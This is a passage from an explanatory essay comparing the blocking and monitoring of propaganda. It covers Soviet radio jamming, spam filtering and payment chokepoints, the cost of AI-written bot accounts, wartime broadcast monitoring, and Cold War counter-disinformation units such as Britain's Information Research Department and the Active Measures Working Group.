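The end of jamming probably caused some of the rise. Radio Liberty gained most in Moscow and Leningrad, where the jamming had been heaviest. The audiences of the other Western stations, which the Soviet Union had stopped jamming in 1987, fell slightly, so a general appetite for foreign radio can't explain the rise. Neither point is conclusive, since the two cities were also centres of political debate and Radio Liberty offered more Soviet news than its rivals.

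Most of Radio Liberty's new listeners came from other Western stations, and the total audience grew only a little. Jamming had therefore done more to determine which foreign station people heard than whether they heard one.

Jamming also affected how much listeners heard. The Soviet Union resumed jamming VOA, the BBC and West Germany's Deutsche Welle in August 1980. In a survey soon afterwards, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often than before, and people also listened for shorter periods. By 1984 weekly reach was back to its 1980 level, but this measure doesn't distinguish someone who listens for ten minutes a week from someone who listens every night.

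Between 1985 and 1986 the weekly reach of all Western stations fell from 25.6% to 18.9%, while jamming continued as before. Parta links the fall to livelier Soviet media. A change over a single year could partly reflect a different mix of travellers. Still, relaxing censorship at home may have drawn more listeners away from foreign radio than a new wave of jamming did.

Jamming failed to isolate the Soviet public, which is usually what people mean when they say it failed. But it did reduce listening, mostly in the big cities where the political elite lived, and it made Radio Liberty, the station most critical of the regime, hard to follow. Soviet leaders evidently valued these effects, since they kept jamming the station for 35 years.

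### Where the cost claims come from

Jamming is often said to have cost more than the broadcasts themselves, a claim that AIB (2020), an association of international broadcasters, calls a "theory". Popular Electronics' *Russian Jamming* (1959) reported that for every dollar VOA spent on producing its Polish programmes, Poland had spent over $100 on jamming. The magazine attributed the figure to the Polish government but named no document.

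Poland officially stopped jamming in November 1956, after unrest and complaints in the press, so its new leaders had a reason to emphasise their predecessors' waste. The comparison also tends to inflate the cost ratio, because VOA's programme production costs may leave out the transmitters and Poland had been jamming other stations too. The claim suggests that jamming was expensive, but a hundredfold ratio needs better evidence.

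The best-known estimate of Soviet spending on jamming is $1.2 billion a year. *Jamming Elsewhere*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times editorial, credits it to "British experts" and adds that this was more than all Western governments spent on the broadcasts. The Heritage Foundation's *Losing the War of Ideas in Eastern Europe*, which argues against cuts to the American stations, gives a range of $750 million to $1.2 billion. Neither source explains how its figures were calculated.

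The BBC had published a much lower estimate of $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year, in 1980. It said the Soviet Union spent more on jamming in a week than the BBC's Russian service cost in a year, which again compares the cost of jamming several stations with the budget of one.

These estimates can be roughly checked against the size of the network. Ligachev and Chebrikov put its total power at about 40,000 kilowatts. Running all of it day and night, with transmitters that turned half their electricity into signal, would use about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $35 million at five cents each. Ten thousand staff at $5,000 a year would add $50 million. The total of $85 million is closer to the BBC's estimate than to $1.2 billion, though repairs and new equipment could raise it considerably, and Soviet prices don't convert neatly into dollars.

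Even $155 million was a lot to spend on jamming when the audience could still find the news. A superpower could afford it, but Hungary gave up a quarter of a century earlier because it was poorer and its jamming was less effective.

### Email spam and three banks

Filtering spam costs far less than jamming radio, because software can check an email for a tiny fraction of a cent. In the early 2000s, filters learned which words were typical of spam, and spammers changed their wording. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found in 2005 that modest additions to the text could get half of the blocked messages past two common filters. Retraining the filters on altered messages made the additions less effective.

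Spammers could tolerate losing a very high share of their emails. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues took control of part of a large network of infected computers and made some of its spam link to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money. Over 26 days, the network tried to send almost 350 million of these emails.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
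|---|---|---|
| Emails the network tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | 82,700,000 | 24% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in about $2,700, or just under $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost nearly $80 per million, so a pharmacy that paid that price would have lost money. The researchers concluded that the network's operators were probably advertising their own business. Filters had therefore made spam unprofitable for some senders, even though some emails still got through.

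The same research group then looked for a part of the business harder to replace than an email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in nearly a billion spam messages, bought some of the goods and traced the payments. Sellers could get a new web address cheaply within minutes. But three banks handled the card payments for 95% of the advertised drugs, software and imitation luxury goods, and finding another bank took time, money and personal contacts.

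Brand owners and card companies put this to use. In a 2012 follow-up study, Damon McCoy and colleagues described how investigators bought goods, identified the seller's bank and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. Banks closed the sellers' accounts, and several large sales networks shrank or shut down. Other networks began screening their customers to avoid selling to investigators, and each side was soon adapting to the other's methods.

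The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam fell from over 80% of email in 2010 to 47% in 2024. The decline wasn't due only to the banks, since police and technology companies also shut down large networks of infected computers. Pressure on payments does little against people who steal passwords or demand ransoms in cryptocurrency, because neither group needs a bank that accepts cards.

A propagandist who sells nothing has no payments to block, but many spam accounts on social media exist to make money. In January 2026, X withdrew access from apps that reward people for posting. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said in March that the financial incentive for spam would soon disappear, according to Digital Today. But he later said that tools and algorithms alone could hardly distinguish bots from real users at scale.

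### What AI-written accounts cost

In a 2023 cost model, Micah Musser of Georgetown University estimated that language models could cut a propagandist's writing costs by up to 70%. The models would save money even if only about a quarter of their output was usable, because a person can discard a bad draft faster than they can write a good one.

Writing has since become so cheap that opening a fake account can cost more than generating 1,000 posts for it. In 2025 OpenAI charged 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written for its smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano. If a bot reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and conversation before writing a 70-token post, 1,000 posts cost about 13 cents. Cambridge University researchers who tracked the market until July 2025 found that phone verification for a fake account cost about 8 cents with a Russian number, 26 cents with an American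 one and almost $5 with a Japanese one.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year. Platforms can use cheaper models just as bot operators can, but they benefit less because they have to read everyone's posts.

Suppose an operator pays 10 cents for an account, which makes 100 posts before the platform removes it. If one post in 1,000 comes from such accounts, the platform has to scan 100,000 posts to find these 100. Scanning them costs $5 at 500 tokens a post. A person paid $15 an hour then spends five minutes checking the account.

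| Expense for one account | At 2025 prices | After a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: opening the account | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Operator: writing 100 posts | 1.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Platform: scanning 100,000 posts | $5.00 | $0.38 |
| Platform: checking the account by hand | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Platform's spending divided by operator's | 55 | 16 |

Cheaper AI helps the platform more than the operator in this example because scanning was the platform's largest expense, while the operator was already spending very little on text. This advantage shrinks when there are many false positives. If only 9% of flagged accounts are bots, as in the earlier example of state-run accounts, staff have to check about 11 accounts for each one they remove. The platform then spends 166 times as much as the operator at first and 140 times as much after the fall in price. The fall makes less difference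 here because the main expense is human labour, which doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year.

Operators can also spend their savings on better bots by giving each one more background text or a stronger model. Some pay nothing for the writing. Montti reports that spammers on X were using Grok, the platform's own AI model, to post replies automatically.

Raising the price of accounts therefore seems more promising than trying to make text expensive. If an account cost $5 instead of 10 cents, the platform in the example would spend only about 1.2 times as much as the operator at 2025 prices, before counting false positives. Stricter sign-up checks can raise the price of new accounts, but they don't affect accounts that operators have already opened.

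### Flooding

Cheap posts are also useful to censors, who can bury a message under a mass of other material instead of removing it. This is called flooding, and a government can do it even on a foreign platform that it doesn't control. The platform then has to pay to screen the posts that the censor sends.

In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions. Users who searched Twitter for those cities in Chinese found page after page of escort advertisements. In January 2026 Bier accused the Chinese government of filling search results with pornography "whenever there is political unrest". He said the government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts created before X tightened its sign-up controls, according to Domino Theory's *X Says China Floods Site With Porn to Drown Out Unrest*.

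Bier's staff could see login records that outsiders can't, so the accusation deserves some weight. But The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* notes that X published no data and didn't explain how it reached its number. Domino Theory adds that The New York Times and the Stanford Internet Observatory examined the 2022 surge and thought it was probably a coincidence, because it began slightly before the protests. Commercial spammers advertise escorts to Chinese users, while networks linked to the Chinese state usually post political messages. The evidence that the 2022 flooding was deliberate is therefore weak, though the spam still hid news of the protests.

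The evidence that Chinese officials use distraction at home is firmer. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied leaked emails from a local propaganda office and estimated in 2017 that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most changed the subject or praised the country instead of arguing with critics. At 13 cents per thousand posts, a language model could write that many for about $58,000.

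Flooding the results of one search would cost far less. If witnesses publish 100 posts an hour about a protest and a censor adds 9,900 of its own, only one result in 100 is genuine. Someone who reads the latest 50 results has a 60% chance of seeing no genuine post. The censor's posts cost about $1.30 an hour to write, or nothing if they are copied advertisements.

The accounts are again the more valuable resource, because the censor may lose them by using them. Digital Today reports that X removed about 1.7 million spam bots in a year. At that rate, clearing a pool of 5 to 10 million would take three to six years if nobody added more.

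X could also leave the spam in place and rank search results by each account's history, so that posts from accounts with no real followers appear last. Readers would then find posts by established journalists and activists despite the spam, but a video from a protester who had opened an account that morning would also appear near the bottom.

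## Listening instead of blocking: broadcast monitoring

Someone who blocks a message may still need to know its contents. In the 1930s France jammed Radio Berlin to keep Nazi propaganda from the French public, but the government soon realised it needed to follow the programmes itself. It kept jamming them in France and listened from Switzerland, as Roop recounts in *Foreign Broadcast Information Service History, Part I* (1969).

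France could both jam broadcasts and monitor them because jamming works only in some places. A censor who destroys a letter, or a platform that removes an account, usually loses the chance to see what the sender would have done next. Leaving the sender alone allows more harm, and the screener tends to learn less each day as the sender's habits become familiar. Waiting makes sense only while the value of another day of watching outweighs the harm done that day, and the screener has to guess how much it will learn and how much harm the sender will do.

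### How monitoring began

In the early summer of 1939 the BBC sent about 60 linguists and technicians by bus to Wood Norton Hall, a country house near Evesham, to listen to foreign stations. They flooded the BBC's London offices with thousands of words that seemed useless. Malcolm Frost, who ran the BBC's overseas intelligence department, brought the work under control, and by the end of 1940 BBC Monitoring had a news bureau and an editorial department.

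American newspapers and radio networks also began listening in 1939, but mostly to English-language programmes that the Nazis made for Americans. The Princeton Listening Center, which opened at Princeton University on 27 November 1939, studied what the broadcasts were meant to achieve. With money from the Rockefeller Foundation, its staff recorded, translated and analysed programmes from Berlin, London, Paris and Rome.

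Mercado (2001), in *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, attributes the government's interest in monitoring foreign broadcasts to Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state who worried that war would close American embassies and cut off their reports. President Roosevelt provided $150,000 from an emergency fund, and on 26 February 1941 the money reached the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated American radio. The commission set up the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service in an old garage in Washington and hired Harold Graves, director of the Princeton Listening Center, to help organise it. The service later became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service and part of the CIA.

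### From recording to report

Engineers in Maryland tuned in to foreign stations and recorded them. Linguists listened through the static and translated what they heard. Editors chose what to pass on, and from 18 November 1941 they published a daily report of translations. Analysts compared the latest broadcasts with earlier ones and wrote about what had changed.

The monitoring analysts issued their first analytic report on 6 December 1941. They noted that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was not appealing for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts were right about the change in tone, but they gave no date or target, and American officials already thought war was likely.

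From January 1943 the service's German section issued a weekly analysis. It used German broadcasts to other countries and summaries of Germany's domestic programmes, which staff could hear in London through a partnership with the BBC. Analysts could therefore compare what the German government told foreigners with what it told its own people.

The work depended on skills that few people had. A recruiter who visited the internment camps for Japanese Americans interviewed 174 people, tested 100 and found 22 well qualified. Five of the best accepted jobs, and another government agency took at least one of them before he could start.

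### How analysts inferred intentions

Graves later recalled having no idea how to analyse propaganda until someone suggested classifying and counting it. According to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), analysts soon found they could recognise patterns without counting and abandoned an elaborate coding system devised by the psychologist Jerome Bruner. They learned each station's habits and looked for departures from them.

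Two Chinese examples show why a station's past matters more than how threatening it sounds. In 1971 China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft entering its airspace. It had done nothing after the previous 495, so an analyst could safely expect nothing this time. In December 1978 China's warnings to Vietnam contained threats it had not used since invading India in 1962. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later.

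Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, described the reasoning in his 1959 book *Propaganda Analysis*. Leaders assess their situation, form expectations and choose a policy. Their propagandists then choose a goal that serves the policy and a technique that serves the goal. The analyst starts with the broadcast and works backwards, asking which goal would explain it and which policy or expectation would explain the goal.

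The book's best-known example concerns the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany later fired at Britain. In 1943 German propaganda was promising the public retaliation for Allied bombing. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of the book, outlines how British analysts interpreted this:

1. They assumed that German propagandists wouldn't deliberately mislead their own people about an increase in German power. Germany therefore really did have some kind of new weapon.
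2. They reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not promise retaliation too long before it could happen, because the public would grow impatient.
3. They allowed him a maximum of about three months. A firm promise therefore implied that German leaders expected to use the weapon within that time.

The second step was plausible. The German Propaganda Archive's *First Results of the V-1* explains that the weapons gave Germans hope but made them overconfident, which was a problem for Goebbels. The first flying bombs didn't reach London until June 1944, but the analysts were estimating what German leaders expected. The German military had planned to begin the attacks in December 1943, but Allied bombing and production problems delayed them.

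By early 1943, British intelligence had learned of the weapons from agents' reports and secret recordings of German prisoners, without relying on broadcasts. The analysts' main contribution was to estimate the timing from broadcasts, a source independent of the agents and prisoners.

### How often the analysts were right

After the war, George checked the American analysts' inferences against captured German documents, including Goebbels's diaries. He found that 81% of the inferences that could be scored were accurate. The accuracy of the rest is unknown.

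The score probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat, because George was judging a group he had belonged to. The diaries are also an imperfect check, since Doob (1950) warns in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* that Goebbels always exaggerated the importance of his own work. More importantly, the score doesn't show how well an informed person could have guessed without the broadcasts. If German policy seldom changed, someone who always predicted no change would also have scored well.

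American analysts did less well than the British on the V-weapons. They also missed signs of German concern about North Africa before the Allies landed there in November 1942. Nobody had told them to look for them, so they kept searching for German views on a possible invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

The method had a notable success in Korea. Terrazas (2021), in *Propanal*, reports that on 1 November 1950 the service's analysts inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered the war. This was much closer to the truth than the 18,000 "volunteers" that other intelligence organisations were reporting.

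Another CIA office nevertheless called it "dangerous" to infer anything from propaganda beyond its nature and direction. The service began to print a warning on its reports, advising readers to test such conclusions against other evidence. The advice was sensible but worked best if the analysts reached their conclusions independently. A RAND study recommended keeping them separate from political analysts for this reason.

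### When the sender knows that analysts are listening

A sender who knows that analysts are monitoring them can plant a false signal. On 13 June 1941, nine days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the Nazi Party's newspaper published an article by Goebbels suggesting that Germany's airborne capture of Crete was a rehearsal for invading Britain. The police then made a show of confiscating the paper, as if he had revealed a secret.

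Even occasional deception can make a good signal much less useful. Suppose 5 out of 100 tense weeks end in an attack, and a certain phrase appears in 4 of those 5 weeks and in 5% of the other 95. An analyst who hears the phrase can estimate a 46% chance of an attack. If the sender plants the phrase often enough that it appears in 20% of the weeks without an attack, the chance falls to 17%.

According to the CIA's 1988 paper, propaganda still tends to reveal policy because people try to keep their words consistent with their actions. A government about to start a war has to prepare its own public, and may confuse its supporters if it sends false signals too often. Analysts therefore have reason to trust a government's domestic broadcasts more than its foreign ones, but a government loses very little by planting a single article.

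Silence is harder to interpret. Before the Allied landings in Italy, American monitors listened for any hint that Germany expected the invasion and found none. The Germans might not have known, or they might have known and kept quiet.

### Letting a spy's letter through

Mail censors could also learn from messages they didn't stop. Carl Hans Lody, a German naval reservist, arrived in Britain in August 1914 posing as an American tourist and began reporting to an address in Stockholm. British counter-intelligence already knew about the address, so his first telegram drew attention to him. He then wrote letters in English and German without code or secret ink.

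The authorities left Lody free for about a month, apparently hoping he would lead them to other spies. They held back nearly all his letters but forwarded one, which repeated a false rumour that Russian troops had landed in Scotland and were travelling south by train. Forwarding it might mislead the Germans, and it made the route look safe. When he wrote about ships at Liverpool, they decided he had become too dangerous and ordered his arrest. A firing squad shot him at the Tower of London in November.

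This approach was safer than leaving a spy alone, because the censors could stop each harmful letter without telling the writer. They couldn't do so indefinitely, since Lody's superiors might have noticed how little they were receiving. Waiting doesn't seem to have uncovered anyone else, as Lody appears to have worked alone.

A platform can do something similar by quietly showing an account's posts to fewer people. But the account's operators can see its view counts, so they are likely to notice sooner than Lody did.

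### What a takedown costs the analyst

When a platform removes a network, outside researchers can no longer see its accounts. From 2018, Twitter published the posts of state-backed networks it had removed, starting with more than 10 million tweets from Russian and Iranian operations. Researchers could then study how a network had behaved over several years. Twitter stopped the releases after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

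Researchers lost free data and a monitoring tool as well as the removed accounts. Until 2023 academics could collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. That year Twitter introduced prices of $5,000 a month for 1 million posts and, reportedly, $42,000 a month for 50 million, the cheapest large package. Replacing the old allowance would have cost about half a million dollars a year. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

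European law restores some of this access. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to let qualified researchers collect publicly available data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can also apply through a national regulator for data that the public can't see, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study a serious risk to the Union.

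Those conditions protect users' privacy, but they make the law more useful for studying old campaigns than for catching new ones. The false video about James Talarico spread widely within a day, well before any regulator could have processed an application. The law has also been hard to enforce. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

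Researchers can also work around the loss by counting the posts that contain a keyword, as the Clemson researchers did for the Zelenskyy stories. Wartime analysts gave up elaborate counting because they learned more from reading, but researchers today often have to count because they can no longer afford to read the posts.

A count shows how far a story has spread, but not who spread it. If 5,000 posts mention a yacht, they could come from 5,000 people posting once each or 50 bots posting 100 times each. Detecting coordinated accounts requires data on which account posted what and when. Researchers also can't count mentions of a story unless they already know about it.

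### How far independent detection has shrunk

The decline is clear, but its size is uncertain. In a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, academics reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 that had stalled and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Researchers whose work had suffered may have been more likely to respond, so the survey can't show what share of all research stopped.

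Institutions have since withdrawn as well. In 2024 Stanford University wound down most of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had analysed many of the networks that platforms removed. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation.

Political pressure also weakened wartime monitoring. In 1944 a congressional committee cut the American service's budget by 30% without giving a reason. The service's director blamed the cut on a congressman's feud with the Federal Communications Commission and on a dispute over staff whom another congressman had accused of disloyalty. Government intelligence analysts protested because they depended on the reports.

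Independent researchers at Clemson and DFRLab still expose Russian campaigns, and AI companies publish what they find in operators' requests. But much of the best evidence now comes from companies that decide what to release, and outsiders have fewer ways to check that evidence or to find what the companies missed.

### Open broadcasts and personal feeds

Anyone with a suitable receiver could hear a shortwave broadcast, so analysts in Princeton and Evesham could study the same programme that reached the public. Social media feeds differ from user to user, so a researcher who finds a post may not know who saw it, and only the platform has the full record.

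Volunteers can show researchers what appears in their feeds, but a small group will miss messages aimed at a narrow audience. If a platform shows a post to one user in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 randomly chosen volunteers will see it. Researchers can also set up test accounts, but an account without a real person's history may receive different posts.

Wartime analysts also knew who was speaking. Radio Berlin belonged to the German government, so a change in its programmes could reveal something about German policy. Researchers who find a network of fake accounts first have to work out who runs it. Even if they trace it to a government, a contractor may have chosen the themes to impress its client. The CIA's 1988 paper described a similar difficulty as the Soviet press became freer. Analysts had assumed that a country's leaders controlled what its media published, but a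 surprising article no longer necessarily meant that the leaders had changed their minds.

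## Units that expose and answer propaganda

Wartime monitors wrote mainly for officials, but a counter-propaganda unit also tells the public what it has found. It can expose a message by showing who is behind it, or rebut it by showing that it is false.

To expose a sender, a unit needs proof it can publish, and the best proof often comes from agents or intercepted messages that a government wants to keep secret. The audience also has to care about the source. Someone who already distrusts Washington may not mind that a story came from Moscow. A rebuttal can work even when the sender is unknown, but it needs facts that people can check, a speaker they trust and a way to reach those who heard the claim. Rebuttals are little use against opinions, such as those in the speeches that Viereck helped to circulate. Both exposure and rebuttal also repeat the message, sometimes to people who would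 not otherwise have heard it.

### Rumour control in wartime America

In the summer of 1942 the Office of War Information, the US government's new publicity agency, began to collect rumours. The Library of Congress's *World War II's "Rumor Control" Project* describes how the office recruited hundreds of taxi drivers, bank workers, teachers and other civilians to report what people around them said. The office used short skits to teach them how to memorise conversations, and wanted the rumours rather than the names of those who spread them. One rumour, reported from seven states, was that the president wanted a socialist state and that democracy would not survive the war.

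Some newspapers answered such rumours in "rumour clinics", a practice the Boston Herald had started in March 1942. They printed each rumour beside the facts, which also gave the rumour more readers. Psychologists Floyd Allport and Milton Lepkin surveyed people in Syracuse, New York, and found them more likely to believe a rumour they had heard before. Officials generally preferred to publish the facts without repeating the rumour, but nobody measured whether this reduced false beliefs.

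The project's organisers knew it might look like domestic spying. One document warned against making a community feel "that a Gestapo is being organized", and an editor ordered the word "Gestapo" removed. Many Americans disliked the idea of the government listening to its own citizens. A group of writers also left the agency in April 1943, complaining that former advertising men preferred salesmanship to honest information. Congress cut most of the agency's domestic budget that year, and the rumour project ended with the war.

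### Britain's Information Research Department

Britain's Labour government set up the Information Research Department in early 1948, a few months after the Soviet Union and its allies created an organisation to coordinate Europe's communist parties. Christopher Mayhew, a junior minister, wanted to answer Soviet propaganda and promote British social democracy as an alternative to both communism and unrestrained capitalism, but the department soon concentrated on attacking communism. It employed about 400 people at its height in the 1960s, and much of its money came from the secret fund that also financed the intelligence agencies.

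Its researchers read Soviet newspapers, laws and speeches and wrote briefing papers for politicians, trade union officials and journalists. They often used the Soviet government's own words. In 1949, for example, Britain presented the United Nations with a translation of the Soviet code on corrective labour. Soviet diplomats could hardly call their own law a lie, as they could a refugee's story.

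The department usually gave journalists its papers on condition that they did not name the source. Readers therefore couldn't tell that a government office had selected and supplied an article's facts. This was laundering, even when every fact was correct. The department also subsidised books and helped to publish translations of George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. In 1949, Orwell gave it the names of 38 people he thought too sympathetic to communism to write for it.

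In 2020 the news agency Reuters reported, citing newly released files, that the British government had secretly funded it in the 1960s and 1970s to expand its coverage of the Middle East and Latin America. Officials hid the money in the BBC's subscription payments. The historian Rory Cormac found that the department had also forged at least 11 statements by the Soviet news agency Novosti between 1965 and 1972.

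The most serious case was in Indonesia. In 1965, British propagandists in Singapore wrote newsletters that claimed to come from patriotic Indonesians abroad and called for the elimination of the country's Communist Party. The army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people in the following months. The newsletters had encouraged violence, but nobody can say how much they contributed to the killings, since the killers had their own reasons and organisations.

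By the early 1970s the department was also working at home, helping the government's campaign to join the European Economic Community. Foreign Secretary David Owen closed it in 1977, amid worries about its cost and its links with right-wing journalists. The Guardian revealed its existence in January 1978. If the department had published under its own name, it would have placed fewer articles, but readers would have had less reason to doubt the accurate ones once they learned who wrote them.

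### The Active Measures Working Group

The US government had largely stopped answering Soviet disinformation by the late 1970s, although the Soviet Union was producing more of it. The Reagan administration formed the Active Measures Working Group in 1981 to start answering it again. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for deceptive operations to influence foreign opinion and events, including forgeries and front organisations.

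*Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) is a history of the group. The State Department ran the group, with members from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad. It had no budget of its own and relied on fewer than 20 part-time staff.

The group called its method "Report-Analyze-Publicize". Embassies reported suspicious documents and articles, specialists examined them, and the agencies agreed on what they could declassify. The group then published short papers and sent teams to brief foreign officials and journalists. Dennis Kux, its first chairman, limited the group to cases it could prove in public, so some operations went unanswered, but the published cases were hard to dismiss.

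The briefings encouraged editors to check what they received. An Austrian publication that was sent a forged document asked the US embassy about it, and the Austrian press then reported that the document was forged. There is less evidence that exposure deterred the forgers. The Americans detected 4 Soviet forgeries in 1980 and 12 in 1983, though the increase may partly reflect a better search.

### How the group answered the AIDS story

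On 17 July 1983 the pro-Soviet Indian newspaper Patriot published an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"* reproduces a September 1985 telegram in which the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the claim. The KGB said it wanted people abroad to believe that secret American weapons experiments had "spun out of control". On 30 October that year the Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta repeated the claim and cited Patriot, without mentioning that its source was an anonymous letter more than two years old.

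In the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), the working group describes what happened next. An American diplomat in New Delhi asked Patriot's editor about the letter, and the editor couldn't remember publishing anything like it. The US embassy publicised this answer, and newspapers in India, Bangladesh and Brazil reported it. The Soviet embassy in Bangladesh then wrote to give the publication date. The correction was accurate, but it let the Americans compare the two articles and show that the "revelations" were old and that Literaturnaya Gazeta had copied several almost word for word.

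In 1986 Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, gave the story a scientific version. He argued that scientists at Fort Detrick, a US Army laboratory in Maryland, had made the virus in 1977 by combining a sheep virus with one that causes leukaemia in people. A brochure with this theory circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, and newspapers in Africa and India took it up. Soviet-bloc media repeatedly described Segal as French.

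The group answered Segal on the science. Nobody had cloned either virus before 1983, so nobody could have spliced them together in 1977. Stored blood samples also showed that people in Africa had carried the AIDS virus decades earlier. The group quoted Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet Union's leading AIDS expert, who was asked in 1986 whether the United States had made the virus and replied, "Perhaps it was the Martians." Zhdanov had no reason to protect the Pentagon, so his answer might persuade sceptical readers in Delhi or Lagos who distrusted American scientists.

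This evidence proved that the story was false and that Soviet media were spreading it. It didn't include a KGB order, which historians found much later in Bulgarian archives. The campaign continued for nearly two years despite the evidence. In 1987 the story appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press and reached over 80 countries in 30 languages.

American diplomats refused to cooperate with the Soviet Union on AIDS research while it kept repeating the charge. In September 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz complained to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who reportedly said Moscow would try to stop the story, according to Terry Atlas of the Chicago Tribune (1987). When they met in Moscow in October, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev angrily showed Shultz a marked-up copy of the group's latest report and said the report amounted to "nourishing hatred" for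 his country. Shultz, who hadn't seen the report, refused to apologise and complained about the "bum dope" the Soviets were spreading about AIDS.

On 30 October the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story, and Soviet scientists did so in official media. In 1988 the two governments agreed to meet regularly about disinformation and set up a fax link for urgent complaints.

### How much credit the group deserves

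Schoen and Lamb argue that the report made Gorbachev see that disinformation was hurting relations with the United States. They concede that he might have come to this view anyway, but think the group's work led him to it sooner. They rely heavily on interviews with the group's members and recommend similar work today, so their assessment is not neutral.

The timing also complicates their account, because Shevardnadze had reportedly offered to act a month before Gorbachev's outburst. The argument over the report therefore can't have started the change, although the report itself and earlier American complaints may have helped. The Soviet government also had a practical motive, since the Politburo had approved more AIDS research with Western experts, according to a 1987 US State Department cable. The cable also said that Soviet health officials rejected the charges, but predicted that the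 charges were unlikely to disappear soon. In early 1988, McSweegan wrote in *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS* that it was too early to tell whether the reversal came from Gorbachev's policy of openness or from rival factions.

These explanations are compatible. The group gave American diplomats a specific, documented complaint, and the diplomats could withhold the help with AIDS that the Soviet government wanted. Without the evidence, Soviet officials could have denied the campaign more easily, but evidence alone had not stopped it in 1986.

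The claim that the group helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union has much less support. Schoen and Lamb cite insiders who believed that Soviet spending on active measures grew three to five times during the 1980s. Nobody has shown that the group caused this growth, and the Soviet government may have spent more because it thought its propaganda was working.

In *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, the historian Douglas Selvage also credits the group, but for steady exposure over several years. He is more critical of the wider Western record, because the United States and its allies also spread disinformation, though less of it. Even Schoen and Lamb mention that the Iran-Contra investigation found another Reagan-era group making forgeries and trying to influence American opinion. Soviet officials who knew of such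 work, or of Britain's forged Novosti statements, could easily answer American complaints by pointing to it.

Changing Moscow's behaviour was also easier than changing what people believed. *Disinformation squared* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2013) traces the earliest versions of the myth to the West. In 1983, some gay Americans accused their government of creating the virus, and many Black Americans knew that government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The KGB added Fort Detrick to the story and spread it worldwide, but it hadn't created that distrust. Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role in 1992, yet the Russian outlet Sputnik was repeating Segal's theory in 2018. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, took such theories seriously and delayed effective treatment, which may have caused up to 300,000 deaths.

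The group declined soon after its success. According to one of Schoen and Lamb's sources, Shultz told State Department staff not to produce another such report, and in 1988 Congress gave the task to the US Information Agency. Experienced members left. One newcomer was the FBI's Robert Hanssen, who was spying for Moscow. The last report came out in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

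### Four newer units

Governments rebuilt this kind of work after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. They divided exposure and rebuttal in different ways.

| Unit | Founding reason | Staff | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| East StratCom Task Force, European Union, 2015 | Russian disinformation about Ukraine | About ten at first | A public database of pro-Kremlin claims, with rebuttals |
| Global Engagement Center, US State Department, 2016 | Terrorist recruitment, and soon also propaganda by foreign states | About 120 in 2024 | Exposing foreign campaigns and funding research and projects abroad |
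| VIGINUM, France, 2021 | Foreign interference in elections and public debate | About 50 | Technical reports on how foreign networks spread material |
| Psychological Defence Agency, Sweden, 2022 | Rebuilding the country's civil defence | About 45 at first | Training officials and journalists, and public warnings about foreign campaigns |

The European task force mistakenly listed articles from three Dutch outlets as pro-Kremlin disinformation, partly because of poor translation. The outlets sued, and in 2018 the Dutch parliament called for the task force's website to close. The task force withdrew the entries and kept working, but the case showed how easily a list of foreign propaganda can include a country's own press.

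France tried to prevent this by giving VIGINUM a narrow task. The unit looks for campaigns that involve a foreign actor, spread misleading content by artificial means and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. An ethics committee monitors its work. VIGINUM describes the accounts and websites behind a campaign and mostly leaves others to dispute the content. In 2025 it published an analysis of 77 operations by Storm-1516, the campaign behind the Zelenskyy stories.

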